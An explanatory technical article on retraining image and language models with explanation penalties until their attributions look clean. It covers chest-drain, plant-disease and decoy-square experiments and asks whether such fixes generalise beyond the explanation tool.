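# Retraining a Model Until Its Explanations Look Clean, and Whether the Fix Generalises

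## Spurious features, explanation tools and the retraining loop

A machine learning model learns to predict labels from examples, but this doesn't guarantee that it uses the evidence a person would use. Developers can inspect a trained model with explanation methods, which report what its outputs depend on or what its internal activations contain. If they find something irrelevant to the task, they can penalise it, retrain the model and inspect again, until the tool flags nothing. *Explanatory Interactive Machine Learning* (Teso and Kersting, 2019) gave this kind of correction its usual name, explanatory interactive learning (XIL). The early work concerned small classifiers, but by late 2026 Fel, Kowal and colleagues were penalising internal features of language models with up to 32 billion parameters (*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*).

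Radiology provides a well-documented case of the underlying problem. A pneumothorax is a lung collapse caused by air leaking into the space between the lung and the chest wall. The common treatment is a chest drain, a tube that shows up clearly on an X-ray. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) describes an audit of a neural network trained on CXR14, a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays. A radiologist reviewing the network's errors noticed that many of the pneumothoraces it missed had no drain. The team then sorted the pneumothoraces in the test set by whether a drain was visible. The network's AUC, the probability that it ranks a random sick patient above a random healthy one, was 0.87 overall, but 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without. Four in five of the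 pneumothoraces had drains, so the overall figure mostly reflected patients already being treated. An untreated pneumothorax can kill, while a treated one is usually benign, so the network was weakest on the patients who most needed a diagnosis.

A gap in AUC does not prove that a network detects drains, since a lung that needs a drain may also be more visibly collapsed. *RadEdit* (Pérez-García, Bond-Taylor and colleagues, 2023) tested this directly on another classifier, using an image generator to erase the pneumothorax from X-rays while keeping the drain. The classifier's accuracy was 93.3% on real test images but 17.9% on the edited ones, because it still predicted a pneumothorax in most of them. A second classifier, which the team had also trained to outline the pneumothorax and the drain, reached 81.7% on the edited images, so poor editing is unlikely to be the main cause of the drop.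 The ordinary test set could reveal little of this problem, because only 16 of its images showed a drain without a pneumothorax.

Those classifiers predate 2025, but in August 2026 *Look What the Probes Dragged In!* (Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues, 2026) reported signs of the problem in MedCLIP, a model pre-trained on X-rays and medical text. The evidence is weaker, because the AUC gap between images with and without drains was only 0.028 and some of the drain labels were wrong.

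### What makes a feature spurious

The drain is a spurious feature, an input property that predicts the label in the training data but is not part of the task. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey, formally defines a correlation between the label and an input feature as spurious if the feature is not relevant to solving the task in the intended way. Even a perfect correlation can be spurious, so spurious features cannot be identified from the data alone. The survey's running example is Waterbirds, a standard benchmark in which a model must tell waterbirds from landbirds and the waterbirds mostly appear in front of water. The background is spurious for this task, but if the task were to classify habitats, the background would be relevant and the bird would be spurious.

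Some of these correlations exist in the world, and others come from data collection, as when only the waterbird photographs carry a photographer's signature. Better sampling can remove the signature problem, but even a perfectly representative sample of hospital X-rays would still include many with drains.

Ordinary training cannot remove a spurious feature that predicts every label. Training adjusts a model's parameters to lower a loss, a number that measures how far the outputs are from the labels. Suppose that every training image with a pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) shows a drain and that no other image does. Let f₁ be a model that detects the pneumothorax and f₂ a model that detects the drain. On every training image f₁(x) = f₂(x), so the two models have the same loss, and no other measure computed from their outputs and the labels can distinguish them. Adding more images of the same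 kind does not help. The usual remedies give extra weight to counterexamples, which here would be images that show a drain without a pneumothorax or a pneumothorax without a drain. Fel and colleagues point out that there are no counterexamples under perfect confounding.

When two rules achieve the same loss, training can still consistently favour one of them. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, built a toy dataset of 5 × 5-pixel colour images in which two separate rules fitted every label. In one class the four corner pixels shared a colour and the three top-middle pixels all differed; in the other class neither was true. Their network learned the corner rule every time they restarted training. According to the 2024 survey, such preferences arise partly because training tends to favour the feature that is easier to learn and the one with less noise. A drain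 is probably both easier to learn and less noisy than a faint lung edge.

In real data the correlation is usually slightly less than perfect. About 1% of the images in the dataset that Pérez-García and colleagues used show a drain without a pneumothorax, and those images contain the missing information. But getting all of them wrong raises a model's loss very little, and a large network can memorise them one by one without changing its rule.

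Average accuracy hides this kind of failure. Researchers therefore split the test data by every combination of true label and spurious feature, measure accuracy in each group and report the lowest figure, called worst-group accuracy. For the X-rays, the four groups are pneumothorax with a drain, pneumothorax without a drain, a drain without pneumothorax, and neither. If drain and disease are both present or both absent in 95 of every 100 test images, a model that detects only drains has an average accuracy of 95% and a worst-group accuracy of 0%.

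### Reliance and mere presence

A model relies on a feature when its output depends on that feature. A feature can also be present in a model that does not rely on it. Fel and colleagues give the example of a résumé screener whose activations, the numbers its layers pass forward, encode the applicant's gender, even though changing the gender would not change the score.

The difference can be stated exactly in the simplest case. Let z be the list of activations at some layer, and let v be the direction in which z moves when the feature changes. Let the output be s(z) = ⟨w, z⟩ + b, where ⟨w, z⟩ is the sum of the products of matching entries of w and z. Moving z by an amount t along v changes the output by t⟨w, v⟩. If ⟨w, v⟩ = 0, the model does not rely on the feature, however much z varies along v.

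### Explanation methods

Most of the methods below produce attributions, which are scores for how much each input feature or internal direction contributed to an output. The scores for an image form a heat map.

Input gradients take the least computation. The developer takes the derivative of the output with respect to each pixel, and a large value means that a small change to that pixel would change the output. Ross and colleagues chose them for retraining because they are fast enough to compute for a whole dataset during training. But a gradient describes only the immediate neighbourhood of an input. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) illustrates the problem with the function f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x), which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, although setting x to 0 would change the output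 from 1 to 0.

Their own method, integrated gradients, compares the input x with a baseline x′, such as a black image. It follows the straight line from the baseline to the input, averages the gradient along the way and multiplies by the distance covered:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

In the example, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the path from the baseline, 0, to 2, and 0 on the second half. The average gradient is ½, so the score is ½ × 2 = 1, which is the whole change in the output. In general, the scores of all the features add up to F(x) − F(x′). The scores depend on the choice of baseline. If the baseline is a black image, a pixel that is already black scores zero no matter how the model uses it.

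Grad-CAM (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) maps the regions of an image that raise a convolutional network's score for a class. Convolutional networks slide small filters across an image to produce grids of activations. Grad-CAM takes the grids from the last convolutional layer, weights each by the average gradient of the class score with respect to it, adds them together and sets negative totals to zero. The map is coarse, 14 × 14 cells for the VGG network in the paper, so a thin tube and the lung edge next to it can easily share a cell. It also doesn't show regions that count against the class, because their negative totals are set to zero.

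LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) works without access to a model's internals. It divides an input into pieces that a person can recognise, such as words or image patches, switches off random subsets of them and records the model's predictions. It then fits a linear model to these results, and the linear model's weights are the explanation. Teso and Kersting allow at most k nonzero weights, which keeps the explanation readable but leaves out the remaining pieces. The selection can also be wrong. In a test on tabular data, Ross and colleagues found that LIME picked out a single measurement and missed a group of others, although the network's accuracy fell from 92% to 81% without that group.

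A linear probe is a small classifier that takes a model's activations as input and predicts whether some concept, such as a drain, is present. The developer freezes the model and trains only the probe. An accurate probe shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the model relies on it. Pedersen and colleagues attached 17 probes to MedCLIP's image encoder, one after each of its 16 building blocks and one at the end. These probes predicted the disease rather than the drain, and the team compared how confident the predictions became from layer to layer on images with and without drains. A probe computes ⟨z, v⟩ + b from the activations z, so it also supplies a direction v that a developer can penalise. Another common way to get such a direction is to subtract the average activation without the concept from the average activation with it. Retraining shifts the activations,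 so an old probe may fail even though the information is still there. The developer can check for this by training a new probe on the new activations.

### The retraining loop

People were correcting models through explanations before they applied the practice to deep networks. *Leveraging explanations in interactive machine learning* (Teso, Alkan and colleagues, 2023) traces the practice to 2010 work on "explanatory debugging" and to EluciDebug, a 2015 email sorter. EluciDebug displayed the words it used to separate work mail from personal mail, and the user adjusted the words' weights until satisfied. A deep network has no such readable list of weights, so people have to correct it through training.

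Teso and Kersting set out how to do this, starting from a case that ordinary labelling cannot handle, in which the model is right for the wrong reasons. If an X-ray shows both a pneumothorax and a drain, a model that detects only the drain still gives the correct label, so a person checking its output has nothing to correct unless they also see the explanation. Friedrich, Stammer and colleagues (2022), in *A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior*, later described the XIL methods of the time as versions of one cycle: select, explain, obtain feedback, revise. A developer would run the loop as follows.

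1. Train the model on the labelled data.
2. Select some examples and apply the explanation method to the model's predictions on them.
3. Mark whatever the explanation highlights that is not part of the task. A person usually does this, though in the chest X-ray experiment of Fel and colleagues a language model did it.
4. Turn the marks into a training signal, either an explanation penalty, a term in the loss that grows with the attribution of the marked feature, or extra examples in which the marked part varies and the label does not.
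5. Retrain the model with that signal.
6. Explain the predictions again. Stop if the tool flags nothing or the budget has run out; otherwise go back to step 3.

In the algorithms published by Teso and Kersting and by Friedrich and colleagues, the loop ends when the budget runs out or the model is "good enough", a phrase neither algorithm defines. A developer who relies mainly on the explanation tool will tend to take it to mean that the tool flags nothing, in which case the same tool determines both what to penalise and when to stop.

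A retraining loop does not have to end when the explanations look clean. Ross and colleagues ran an early train-explain-retrain cycle that penalised the most prominent gradients of each model in turn, and ended it when accuracy dropped or the explanations stopped changing. They wanted to give an expert a range of models that reasoned differently to choose from, rather than to certify the last one. *From Clinical Intent to Clinical Model* (Zhao, Cornejo Merodio and colleagues, 2026) addressed the drain problem. A clinician named drains as the likely shortcut, and a coding agent, a language model that writes and runs programs, revised the training code over as many as 30 rounds. The agent kept a revision only if it improved a validation metric fixed in advance. It did not use heat maps to decide, and it never had access to the test set.

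### Four meanings of "generalise"

Even when the retraining loop has finished and the heat maps no longer highlight the drain, whether the fix generalises is four separate questions. A good result on one does not guarantee a good result on the others.

When people ask whether the fix generalises, they usually mean whether the model performs better on data where the feature no longer predicts the label. To test this, a developer needs X-rays of untreated pneumothoraces and of patients whose lung has recovered while the drain is still in. Worst-group accuracy is the natural measure. A held-out sample from the same hospital is not enough by itself, because the drain predicts the label there about as well as it did in training.

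A penalty on input gradients reduces the gradients at the marked pixels, so one would expect a clean gradient map even from a superficial fix. Grad-CAM and LIME compute different things and may not agree with that map. The function f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x) shows how two methods can disagree. At x = 2 its gradient is zero, so a gradient penalty there would change nothing, but integrated gradients with a baseline of 0 attribute the entire output to x.

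A model penalised for using the drain can still use spurious features that nobody flagged. Chest X-rays also contain electrode leads, printed text and image borders, and any of these may correlate with the diagnosis in a particular dataset. In the toy images of Ross and colleagues, a network that can no longer use the corners can still use the top row. That is an improvement if the top row is the intended evidence, but if it is another accident of the data, the network has only replaced one spurious feature with another.

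The fix also has to survive further training. Hospitals may fine-tune the model on their own images, or a developer may continue training it without the penalty. If the drain still predicts the label in the new data, training will again favour using it. A model whose activations still encode the drain might need only a small change in its last layer to use it again. How long the fix lasts may therefore depend on whether retraining removed the drain from the activations or only cut its connection to the output. A heat map does not show which of these happened.

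## How an explanation becomes a training penalty

Training responds only to the loss, so a developer who has marked the drain on a heat map needs a way for that mark to change the loss. The "right for the right reasons" loss that Ross and colleagues published in 2017 does this with three terms:

L = − Σₙ Σₖ yₙₖ log ŷₙₖ + λ₁ Σₙ Σⱼ ( Aₙⱼ · ∂/∂xₙⱼ Σₖ log ŷₙₖ )² + λ₂ Σᵢ θᵢ²

Here n runs over training examples, k over classes and j over input features such as pixels. The first term is the ordinary label loss, which is small when the model gives the correct class a high probability ŷₙₖ, since yₙₖ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. The second term is the explanation penalty. A person supplies the mask A, where Aₙⱼ is 1 if pixel j should not matter in image n and 0 otherwise. The derivative is the input gradient, and the mask keeps it only at the pixels that should not matter. The last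 term is standard weight decay, which keeps the parameters θᵢ small. The constants λ₁ and λ₂ set the strengths of the explanation penalty and the weight decay.

The penalty uses logarithms of the probabilities because they performed best in practice. The two-class case suggests why. Let p be the probability of one class and s the difference between the two class scores. The derivative of p with respect to a pixel is p(1 − p) times the derivative of s, while the derivative of the summed log probabilities is (1 − 2p) times the derivative of s. At p = 0.99, these factors are about 0.01 and −0.98. A penalty on the plain probability would therefore almost vanish on images the model classifies confidently, which are most of the training images when the model has a reliable shortcut.

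Ross and colleagues chose to shrink gradients at irrelevant pixels rather than enlarge them at relevant ones. A good model can have small gradients even at relevant pixels when an image lies far from the decision boundary, and nobody knows in advance how large they should be. Friedrich and colleagues point out that people tend to find it easier to name a wrong reason than a right one. They also tested HINT, which rewards attribution on the right region, and note that such a reward cannot guarantee that the model avoids the spurious region.

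The penalty strength λ₁ is hard to choose. Developers normally tune such constants on held-out validation data, but if those data contain the same spurious feature, the model with the best validation score may still use it. Ross and colleagues recommend raising λ₁ until the penalty and the label loss are of similar size. In their tests, being off by a factor of ten made little difference, but a much larger λ₁ made the penalty outweigh the label loss and left the model no more accurate than chance. Only some images need masks. On their toy colour images, about 1,000 masks (5% of the dataset) were enough to switch the network from the corner rule to the top-row rule, and 50 were enough if every training batch included masked images.

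### Two features that always agree

A linear model with two inputs, the intended feature x₁ and the spurious feature x₂, illustrates what the penalty does. The two features are identical in every training example, and the target equals x₁. The model predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, which equals (w₁ + w₂)x₁ on the training data. Any weights (w₁, w₂) that sum to 1 therefore fit the training data perfectly, including (1, 0), which ignores the spurious feature, and (0, 1), which uses only the spurious feature.

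Suppose gradient descent starts from (0, 0) and minimises the squared error. The derivative of the loss is the average of 2(w₁ + w₂ − 1)x₁ · x₁ with respect to w₁, and the average of 2(w₁ + w₂ − 1)x₁ · x₂ with respect to w₂. These are equal because x₁ = x₂, so the weights take identical steps and end at (0.5, 0.5). If a new example has x₂ = −x₁, the model predicts 0.5x₁ − 0.5x₁ = 0.

Now a person marks x₂ as forbidden. The derivative of the prediction with respect to x₂ is w₂, so the penalty is λw₂². All models with w₁ + w₂ = 1 still have zero label loss, but only (1, 0) also has zero penalty. Any positive λ makes (1, 0) the unique minimum, and that model still predicts x₁ when x₂ = −x₁.

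However, once the model fits the data, w₂ shrinks at a rate roughly proportional to λ, so with a tiny λ a short run can stop well before w₂ reaches zero. Weight decay also pulls w₂ away from zero, because among the perfect fits w₁² + w₂² is smallest at (0.5, 0.5). If the loss includes a weight decay term μ(w₁² + w₂²), its minimum has w₂/w₁ = μ/(λ + μ). For λ = 1000 and μ = 0.0001, the values that Ross and colleagues used in most experiments, this ratio is one in ten million.

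The penalty depends on what the person marks. If the person had marked x₁, the same calculation would have selected (0, 1). The example is also an easier case than a real network, because a linear model has the same gradient everywhere, so removing it on the training data also removes it on new data. A deep network's gradient can be close to zero at every training image but large somewhere between them.

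### What the variants penalise

Later methods mostly kept the structure of this loss and replaced the input gradient with another explanation. *Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons* (Schramowski, Stammer and colleagues, 2020) penalised gradients at the last convolutional layer, which Grad-CAM uses. Friedrich and colleagues penalised the normalised Grad-CAM map itself. Both versions need less computation because they do not trace gradients back to the pixels, but Grad-CAM's grid is coarse, so a penalty on a drain can also suppress the lung edge next to it. Penalising the Grad-CAM map also misses any region that counts against the class.

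An input gradient treats the trained model as fixed. In *Right for Better Reasons*, Shao, Skryagin and colleagues (2021) wanted an explanation that also reflected how the training data had shaped the model. They used influence functions, which estimate how a model would change if one of its training examples changed slightly. The full formula includes the inverse of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the parameters. They replaced this inverse with the identity matrix, which leaves ∇ₓ∇_θL, a measure of how changing each pixel would alter the parameter update. They multiplied this by the input gradient and penalised the square of the product inside the mask. The simplification discards information about curvature, which they had said gives a better local approximation than input gradients.

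Contextual decomposition explanation penalisation (CDEP), which Rieger, Singh and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Interpretations are Useful*, does without gradients in the explanation. A person marks a group of features S, such as the pixels of a coloured patch. At each layer the method splits the activations into β, the part it attributes to S, and γ, everything else, and it carries both forward until β + γ equals the class scores. The penalty is

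λ Σₙ Σ_S ‖β(xₙ,S) − tₙ,S‖₁

where t is the importance that the group should have, usually zero, and ‖·‖₁ adds up absolute differences. Because β comes from a forward pass, training needs only ordinary first derivatives. A gradient penalty needs the gradient of a gradient, which according to Rieger and colleagues more than doubles the memory required.

CDEP can also help where a pixel mask cannot. Rieger and colleagues gave each digit class its own colour in a training set of handwritten digits, then inverted the colours in the test set. Colour and shape occupy the same pixels, so no mask can separate them. CDEP penalised the contribution of single pixels, which carry only colour, but not the contribution of groups of pixels. Test accuracy was 0.2% without a penalty, 0.2% with the input-gradient penalty and 31.0% with CDEP. Guessing would give 10%, so CDEP only partly removed the reliance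 on colour.

CDEP's advantage on real images was small. In a skin-cancer dataset, about half of the benign images and none of the malignant ones contained coloured patches. On test images without patches, CDEP raised the AUC from 0.87 to 0.89, while leaving the patched images out of training gave 0.88. The input-gradient penalty lowered the AUC to 0.75, although memory limits had kept the team from tuning that method widely. More seriously, Friedrich and colleagues found that on digits with a grey square that revealed the label, CDEP improved accuracy almost as much when the masks covered irrelevant areas as when they covered the square, so the person's correction may not explain the gain.

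Friedrich and colleagues also timed 50 passes through that digit dataset:

| What the penalty acts on | Training time (seconds) |
|---|---|
| No penalty | 96 |
| Input gradients | 492 |
| Grad-CAM map | 291 |
| Influence functions × input gradients | 1,009 |
| Contextual decomposition | 451 |

*Targeted Activation Penalties Help CNNs Ignore Spurious Signals* (Zhang, Williams and Toni, 2024) avoids second derivatives by penalising the activations themselves. The penalty adds up the activations inside the mask, which is scaled down to fit the grid of each chosen layer. A VGG-16 network completed 11.8 training steps per second with this penalty, compared with 2.6 with the input-gradient penalty and 12.1 with none. Zhang, Williams and Toni also chose to penalise activations because text tags on chest X-rays could still show up in the activations of deeper layers after training with gradient penalties.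 Their penalty acts on the presence of the feature as well as on the model's reliance on it.

### Corrected examples instead of a penalty

CAIPI, the method of Teso and Kersting, changes the training data rather than the loss. It shows a person a prediction with its LIME explanation, and the person marks the components that should not have influenced it. For each marked component, CAIPI adds c copies of the example to the training set, with the same label but a different value for that component. The new value can be random, a chosen alternative or taken from another example of the same class. The last option cannot help when the spurious feature predicts the class perfectly, because every other example of the class has the same value for that feature.

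In the two-feature example, a single copy is enough to determine the weights. The training point (1, 1) with target 1 requires w₁ + w₂ = 1. The copy (1, −1), also with target 1, requires w₁ − w₂ = 1. Only the weights (1, 0) satisfy both equations, and the penalty selects the same weights.

CAIPI works with any model, including those without gradients, such as decision trees, but its copies can be hard to make. Randomising a grey square is easy, but erasing a chest drain from an X-ray without leaving traces takes a good image editor. A penalty needs only a mask. CAIPI also depends more on complete marks. When Friedrich and colleagues marked only half of each grey square, counterexamples raised accuracy by 6.7 percentage points instead of 20.0, because the unmarked half still revealed the label. Accuracy with the input-gradient penalty barely fell. With complete marks, the two approaches can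 perform about equally well. On clothing images with the same kind of square, Teso and Kersting measured a test accuracy of 48% without corrections, 86% with five copies per image and 85% with an input-gradient penalty.

### Biologists correct a plant-disease classifier

Computers generated the corrections in most of these experiments, but Schramowski and colleagues relied on the judgement of plant biologists. The team photographed small discs cut from sugar-beet leaves, some healthy and some inoculated with the fungus that causes Cercospora leaf spot. The discs lay on agar, a nutrient gel. The dataset had 2,410 samples. One network used hyperspectral images, which record many wavelengths, including some beyond the visible range, and another used ordinary colour versions.

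The hyperspectral network reached a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracies on healthy and inoculated samples) of 99%. This was suspicious because only about half of the inoculated samples had visible spots. Grad-CAM maps highlighted large areas of leaf in healthy samples but the agar in inoculated samples, even where the leaf had obvious spots. The agar was informative because its reflectance differed between the two groups.

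A plant physiologist looked at the predictions and maps and decided that the background was always a wrong reason for a prediction. The team used this judgement to make a mask for every image, covering everything except leaf tissue. They then retrained the networks from their original starting weights with the penalty on the last convolutional layer. The physiologist did not have to describe a correct explanation, which would have been difficult for leaves without symptoms.

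The retrained hyperspectral network had a balanced accuracy of 95%. Its maps now highlighted the leaf, and for inoculated samples they often highlighted specific spots, including the disease spots the network had previously ignored. The correction worked less well on the colour images. Accuracy fell from 89% to 87%, and the maps showed that the network still used the background to some extent, although the team tried penalty strengths from 0.1 to 1,000. They think the colour images contain too little information about the leaf itself for an accurate prediction.

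A drop from 99% to 95% would be expected if the network had lost a shortcut, but it does not prove that it had. The team had no test images without the confounded agar, so they replaced the background of the existing ones. When they filled it with the average colour of the non-leaf areas, the original network scored 81% and the retrained one 87%. When they used the average colour of the whole image, the original scored 50%, which is chance level, and the retrained one 82%. The retrained network did better both times, which is good evidence that it relied less on the agar. It still scored well below 95%, so either some reliance remained or the artificial backgrounds themselves lowered its accuracy. The team also chose the penalty strength by looking at the resulting maps, which makes the clean maps weaker evidence than the accuracy on edited images.

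### Penalising each explanation in turn

The physiologist knew that agar was irrelevant, but sometimes nobody can supply a mask. For those cases, Ross and colleagues use a train-explain-retrain cycle that builds one from the model's own explanations. They first train a model without a penalty and compute its input gradients on the training set. They then mask every component whose gradient is at least 0.67 times the largest, typically 2–5% of components, and train a second model with a penalty for using them. They add the components with the second model's largest gradients to the mask before training a third model, and so on.

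Signs that the search is over include falling accuracy, unchanging explanations, and explanations that change only after a large increase in λ₁. On the toy colour images, the first model used the corners and the second used the top row. With no other rule left to find, the third model had noisy explanations and low accuracy, even though the team had raised λ₁ from 1,000 to 1,000,000. The number of accurate models found before this point roughly indicates how many different rules fit the data.

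The procedure cannot distinguish a spurious feature from the intended one, so it penalises whichever the model uses first. In a dataset that combined breast-cancer measurements with irrelevant measurements of iris flowers, the first model relied heavily on the iris measurements, and later models did better on test data without them. On digits with grey squares, the second model recovered normal accuracy, but by the last round some explanations highlighted the squares again. Further rounds can therefore undo a correction. In both cases the researchers knew which model was better because they had built a test set in which the spurious feature no longer helped.

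### From pixels to internal concepts

A pixel mask requires the spurious feature to have a location. A drain has one, but colour, writing style and an applicant's gender may not. Ross and colleagues acknowledged that masks are hard to specify when single input features mean little to a person. Fel and colleagues instead penalise a concept inside the model. They split the model at one layer into an encoder, which turns an input into activations z, and a readout s(z), such as the score for a class. A direction v of length 1 in the space of activations represents the concept. The loss becomes

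L = task loss + λ E[ν(z, v)²]

where ν(z, v) is the attribution of the concept and E is the average over examples. Two of the forms they use are

- gradient: ν(z, v) = ⟨∇s(z), v⟩
- gradient times input: ν(z, v) = ⟨∇s(z), v⟩ ⟨z, v⟩

The gradient form measures how much the readout would change if z moved slightly along v. Gradient times input multiplies this by ⟨z, v⟩, the amount of the concept in the activations. In the two-feature example, let z = (x₁, x₂) and v = (0, 1). The squared attribution is then w₂² for the gradient form, which is the penalty that selected (1, 0), and w₂²x₂² for gradient times input.

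The person now has to supply examples of the concept instead of masks. For Waterbirds, Fel and colleagues placed 64 birds on both a land and a water background, which gave 128 images. They subtracted each bird's activations on land from its activations on water, averaged the differences and scaled the result to length 1. This needs no bird labels. In their tests, directions obtained this way worked better for the penalty than directions from probes. A probe is trained to find the direction that best detects the background, which may differ from the direction in which the activations move when the background changes. If the encoder is also training, the direction v can go out of date, so they recomputed it every 100 steps.

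For a linear readout s(z) = ⟨w, z⟩ + b, the gradient form equals ⟨w, v⟩, so it is zero only when the readout does not rely on the concept. The same holds for gradient times input as long as the activations vary along v. But an encoder that is still training can make ⟨z, v⟩ zero for every input, which removes the gradient-times-input penalty without changing w.

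## Whether the retrained model stops using the feature

A low attribution after retraining shows that the penalty changed the explanation. To find out whether the model still relies on the feature, a developer can change the feature in the test data and measure accuracy.

The developer can test whether the model still relies on the feature by removing it, randomising it so that it carries no information about the label, or reversing it so that it predicts the wrong label. Suppose the intended feature x₁ and the spurious feature x₂ each equal 1 or −1, the correct label is x₁, and the model outputs the sign of 0.4x₁ + 0.6x₂. If the developer removes x₂ by setting it to 0, the model is always right, so this test misses the model's heavy reliance on x₂. If x₂ is random, the model is right half the time, and if x₂ always equals −x₁, it is never right. Even reversal can miss weaker reliance. With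 weights of 0.6 on x₁ and 0.4 on x₂, the model passes all three tests, although x₂ still affects its score.

### Grey squares on digits and clothes

The most favourable evidence comes from images with artificial shortcuts. Decoy MNIST adds a 4 × 4-pixel grey square to one corner of each image of a handwritten digit. The square's shade depends on the digit in the training images but is random in the test images. Decoy Fashion-MNIST does the same with small pictures of clothing. In *One Explanation Does Not Fit XIL*, Friedrich, Steinmann and Kersting (2023) trained a small convolutional network on 60,000 such images with each of the main corrections and tested it on 10,000. The table gives the accuracies in per cent, averaged over five runs.

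| Training | Digits, test | Clothing, training | Clothing, test |
|---|---|---|---|
| No squares in the data | 98.8 | 98.7 | 89.1 |
| Squares, no correction | 78.9 | 99.5 | 58.3 |
| Input-gradient penalty | 98.8 | 98.7 | 89.4 |
| Influence functions × input gradients | 99.1 | 96.6 | 87.6 |
| Counterexamples (CAIPI) | 98.9 | 99.1 | 87.7 |
| Grad-CAM penalty | 97.4 | 90.2 | 78.6 |
| Contextual decomposition (CDEP) | 97.1 | 89.8 | 76.7 |
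| Reward for the right region (HINT) | 96.6 | 99.0 | 58.2 |

The first row shows the network's accuracy when there is no shortcut to learn. On digits, every correction comes within about two points of that accuracy. On clothing, the input-gradient penalty recovers all of the lost accuracy and HINT recovers none.

The training accuracies suggest that the weaker corrections failed in different ways. With HINT, the network scored 99.0% on the training images and 58.2% on the test images, almost the same as with no correction, so it was still using the squares. CDEP and the Grad-CAM penalty lowered training accuracy to about 90%, well below what a network that fully used the squares would reach. Their gap between training and test accuracy was 12 to 13 points, compared with 41 points without correction and 10 points for the network that never saw a square. These two methods probably removed most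 of the reliance on the squares but also made the network worse at recognising clothes.

These networks trained with the correction from the start, but a developer in a retraining loop begins with a model that already uses the shortcut. Friedrich and colleagues tested that case in 2022 by training for 50 passes through the data before switching the correction on. Test accuracy recovered with most methods, but not with CDEP or the influence-function penalty. With the input-gradient penalty, accuracy dropped sharply before recovering.

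### Whether the mask deserves the credit

Even a full recovery does not prove that the person's correction caused it, because an explanation penalty also changes training in ways unrelated to the marked region. It can reduce overfitting, make the output less sensitive to every pixel, or make the model fit the labels more slowly, and any of these can weaken a shortcut. To separate these effects, an experimenter can repeat the training with random or irrelevant masks and keep everything else the same. The difference between the two results measures how much the content of the masks contributed.

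Friedrich and colleagues ran this control on the grey squares. The table shows the change in test accuracy, in percentage points, relative to a network without correction.

| Correction | Digits, correct masks | Digits, arbitrary masks | Clothing, correct masks | Clothing, arbitrary masks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input gradients | +19.9 | +3.3 | +31.1 | +1.4 |
| Grad-CAM | +18.5 | −4.2 | +20.3 | +7.9 |
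| Influence functions × input gradients | +20.2 | −22.1 | +29.3 | −37.3 |
| CDEP | +18.2 | +17.8 | +18.4 | +12.2 |
| HINT | +17.7 | +4.1 | −0.1 | −3.2 |
| CAIPI | +20.0 | +0.3 | +29.4 | −1.2 |

The input-gradient penalty and CAIPI clearly pass the control, since they lose almost all of their gain when the masks are wrong. CDEP gained nearly as much from arbitrary masks as from correct ones on digits, and it kept two thirds of its gain with arbitrary masks on clothing. Without the control, its 18-point improvement would have looked like a successful correction on both datasets. The influence-function penalty does depend on the masks, but wrong masks did so much damage that Friedrich and colleagues suspect training had collapsed.

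In visual question answering, where a model answers a question about an image, the same control overturned a published explanation. The wording of the question is often a spurious feature. If most training questions that begin "What sport" have the answer "tennis", a model can answer "tennis" without using the image. The VQA-CPv2 benchmark exposes this by changing how often each answer occurs between the training and test sets. Two methods, HINT and self-critical reasoning (SCR), had raised accuracy on it by 8 to 10 points by training models to base their answers on the image regions that people consider relevant. SCR penalises a model when an unimportant region influences the correct answer more than an important one does.

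Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020), in *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, repeated the training with bad guidance. For irrelevant guidance, they subtracted each region's human importance score from 1, so that the least important regions became the most important. For random guidance, they drew the scores at random, either once or again on every pass through the data. The original model scored 40.1%. With human guidance, HINT reached 48.2% and SCR 49.1%. With irrelevant or random guidance, HINT reached 48.0% to 48.1% and SCR 49.1% to 49.2%. The differences between good and bad guidance were not statistically significant, and the versions of each method got the same questions right or wrong at least about 90% of the time.

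Shrestha and colleagues concluded that the extra training helped by making the model forget which answers were common. Accuracy on the training set fell from 84.0% to between 69.6% and 75.9%. On VQAv2, where the common answers are the same in training and testing, human guidance lowered accuracy from 64.4% to 61.3%. They then tested the idea directly with a loss that used no guidance at all:

L = BCE(P, A) + λ BCE(P, 0)

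BCE is binary cross-entropy, a standard measure of prediction error. P is the list of scores for all possible answers, and A is the correct list. The second term pushes every score towards zero, whether the answer is right or wrong. Applying it to a fixed 1% of the training data raised test accuracy to 48.9%, about as much as the human guidance had.

Reich and Schultz (2024), in *Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA*, replied that such experiments give guidance little chance to work. These models receive a list of detected objects instead of pixels, and the detector often misses or misnames the relevant one. On another dataset, GQA, they found that only 30% of the training questions came with all the relevant objects. They added the missing objects to the training inputs and tested on questions for which the detector had found everything relevant. When the common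 answers differed between training and testing, accuracy was 62.5% without guidance, 64.2% with HINT and 68.8% with VisFIS, a method that combines several guidance objectives. With the usual training inputs, HINT had lowered accuracy on the same questions from 55.9% to 54.8%.

Their experiment also contains a mild version of the wrong-mask control. The usual way of matching a marked region to detected objects relies on position alone, and more than half of the objects it selects are irrelevant. VisFIS reached 66.4% with that looser matching, so accurate guidance accounts for at least 2.4 points of its 6.3-point gain. Random guidance might have removed more of the gain. The reply makes a good case that guidance can help when the model receives the relevant evidence, but it does not show that accurate guidance produced the earlier gains on VQA-CPv2, since random guidance reproduced them.

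### When the feature has no location of its own

Masks work on grey squares because the square and the digit occupy different pixels. In *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019) tested cases where the separation is less clean. They began with an easy synthetic task in which a network had to distinguish images with one cross from images with two. A box in a bottom corner revealed the class during training, but it appeared in the opposite corner in the validation and test images. Ordinary training produced an AUC of 0, meaning that the network ranked every pair of images from different classes in the wrong order. All the corrections reduced the reliance on the box, although the two that penalised input gradients trained unstably.

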